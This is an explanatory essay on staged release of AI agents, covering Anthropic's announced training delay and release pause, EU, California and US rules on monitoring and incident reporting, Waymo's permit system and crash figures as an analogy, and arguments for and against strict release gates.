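On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The measures affect different stages of a model's life cycle.

Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. The delay gives the company time to prepare, but it isn't by itself evidence of how a finished agent will behave.

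Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, rather than until a set date. How effectively this condition limits release depends on how much improvement the company requires and who checks it.

The third measure is an internal experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. Like a cooldown on a software package, the delay will reveal problems only if people test the model or use it for something else in the meantime.

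Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably this small because other companies, and Anthropic's own smaller projects, would keep going. The estimate doesn't cover the release pause or the 14-day wait, or how many users either would protect from a faulty agent, which could be a larger effect.

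### What the law requires

The main rules in Europe and the United States require developers to watch for serious harm and report it, but none sets out general stages that an ordinary agent must pass through.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, so an agent that sorts job applications would probably count, but Courier probably wouldn't. Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

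The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 60 comes closest to a rule on staging. It lets a provider test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, normally for up to six months, with the approval of a national authority. Participants generally have to give informed consent. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is very close to putting irreversible actions last. But the article doesn't oblige anyone to run such a test.

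Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers includes staged access, such as starting with vetted users and expanding as monitoring results come in, as an example of a safeguard. Companies that sign the code can choose other safeguards.

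#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they review catastrophic risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

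The law doesn't require a company to start with 1% of users, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. A company that writes a staged release into its framework could therefore make that voluntary commitment enforceable, which also gives it a reason to word the framework vaguely.

The law concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it probably would not apply to a million salary notes sent to the wrong people.

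#### The US voluntary framework

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. Government testers could in effect be a small first stage, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement and doesn't prescribe how a company should expand access afterwards.

Officials have gone further in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information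 on the framework. Companies can hardly plan staged releases around conditions they haven't been shown.

A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The bill followed the Hugging Face break-in and isn't law. That ability would make a stop condition workable, but someone would still have to decide when to use it.

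### Waymo's counted miles

Driverless cars show how an outside authority can control a staged release. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public, and a permit can specify where the cars may drive. The regulator can therefore withdraw one permit and leave the others in place.

The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The state acted on dangerous behaviour without waiting for an injury. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

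Waymo also counts the miles its cars drive without a human driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published that month, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million of these miles through June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Meta hasn't published similar figures for Muse.

Even an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence about freeway construction closures, which make up a tiny part of those miles. The total can justify wide use on ordinary streets even when the freeway record justifies a ban on freeway driving. Similarly, an agent could have an excellent record with drafts and still not be ready to make payments.

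A regulator of agents would need comparable information, such as the number of payments an agent made, how many were wrong and how much money people couldn't recover. It could then suspend unsupervised payments and let the agent continue sorting mail. The comparison is less helpful for attacks, because nobody is trying to fool the car when a freeway is closed.

### The case against stricter gates

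Waymo's figures also support the main argument against caution. If the company's analysis is right, its cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same miles. A regulator that kept the cars off the road until they were nearly perfect would have allowed the other 82, assuming the passengers had travelled with human drivers instead. An agent that makes mistakes may likewise be safer than the tired employee it replaces. A gate should therefore compare the agent with what people would otherwise do, rather than require zero errors.

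Competition is another objection to delaying a release. When OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public, when a late product could be costly. If customers respond to a delay by moving to a rival with weaker safeguards, the delay may not protect them. Anthropic announced a pause three months later, so neither company seems to have treated speed as its only concern. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive pressure, but a badly chosen gate would then affect all of them.

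A very strict gate can also prevent a developer from learning enough to pass it. A pilot of 1,000 users who each give an agent 20 tasks a week would need almost three years for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, and by then the company will have replaced the agent many times. With 100,000 users, the same test would take about ten days. If failures count against the release, managers have a reason to discourage complaints or define failure narrowly.

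These objections are strongest for actions that people can reverse. A bad draft wastes a minute of the user's time, so a developer has little reason to run a tiny trial of drafting for months, and wide use would quickly reveal where the agent goes wrong. Releasing permanent deletion or large payments just as quickly would also reveal mistakes, but nobody could undo the losses. A developer could therefore widen drafting quickly and still require approval for payments, which would give up fewer benefits than holding back the entire agent.
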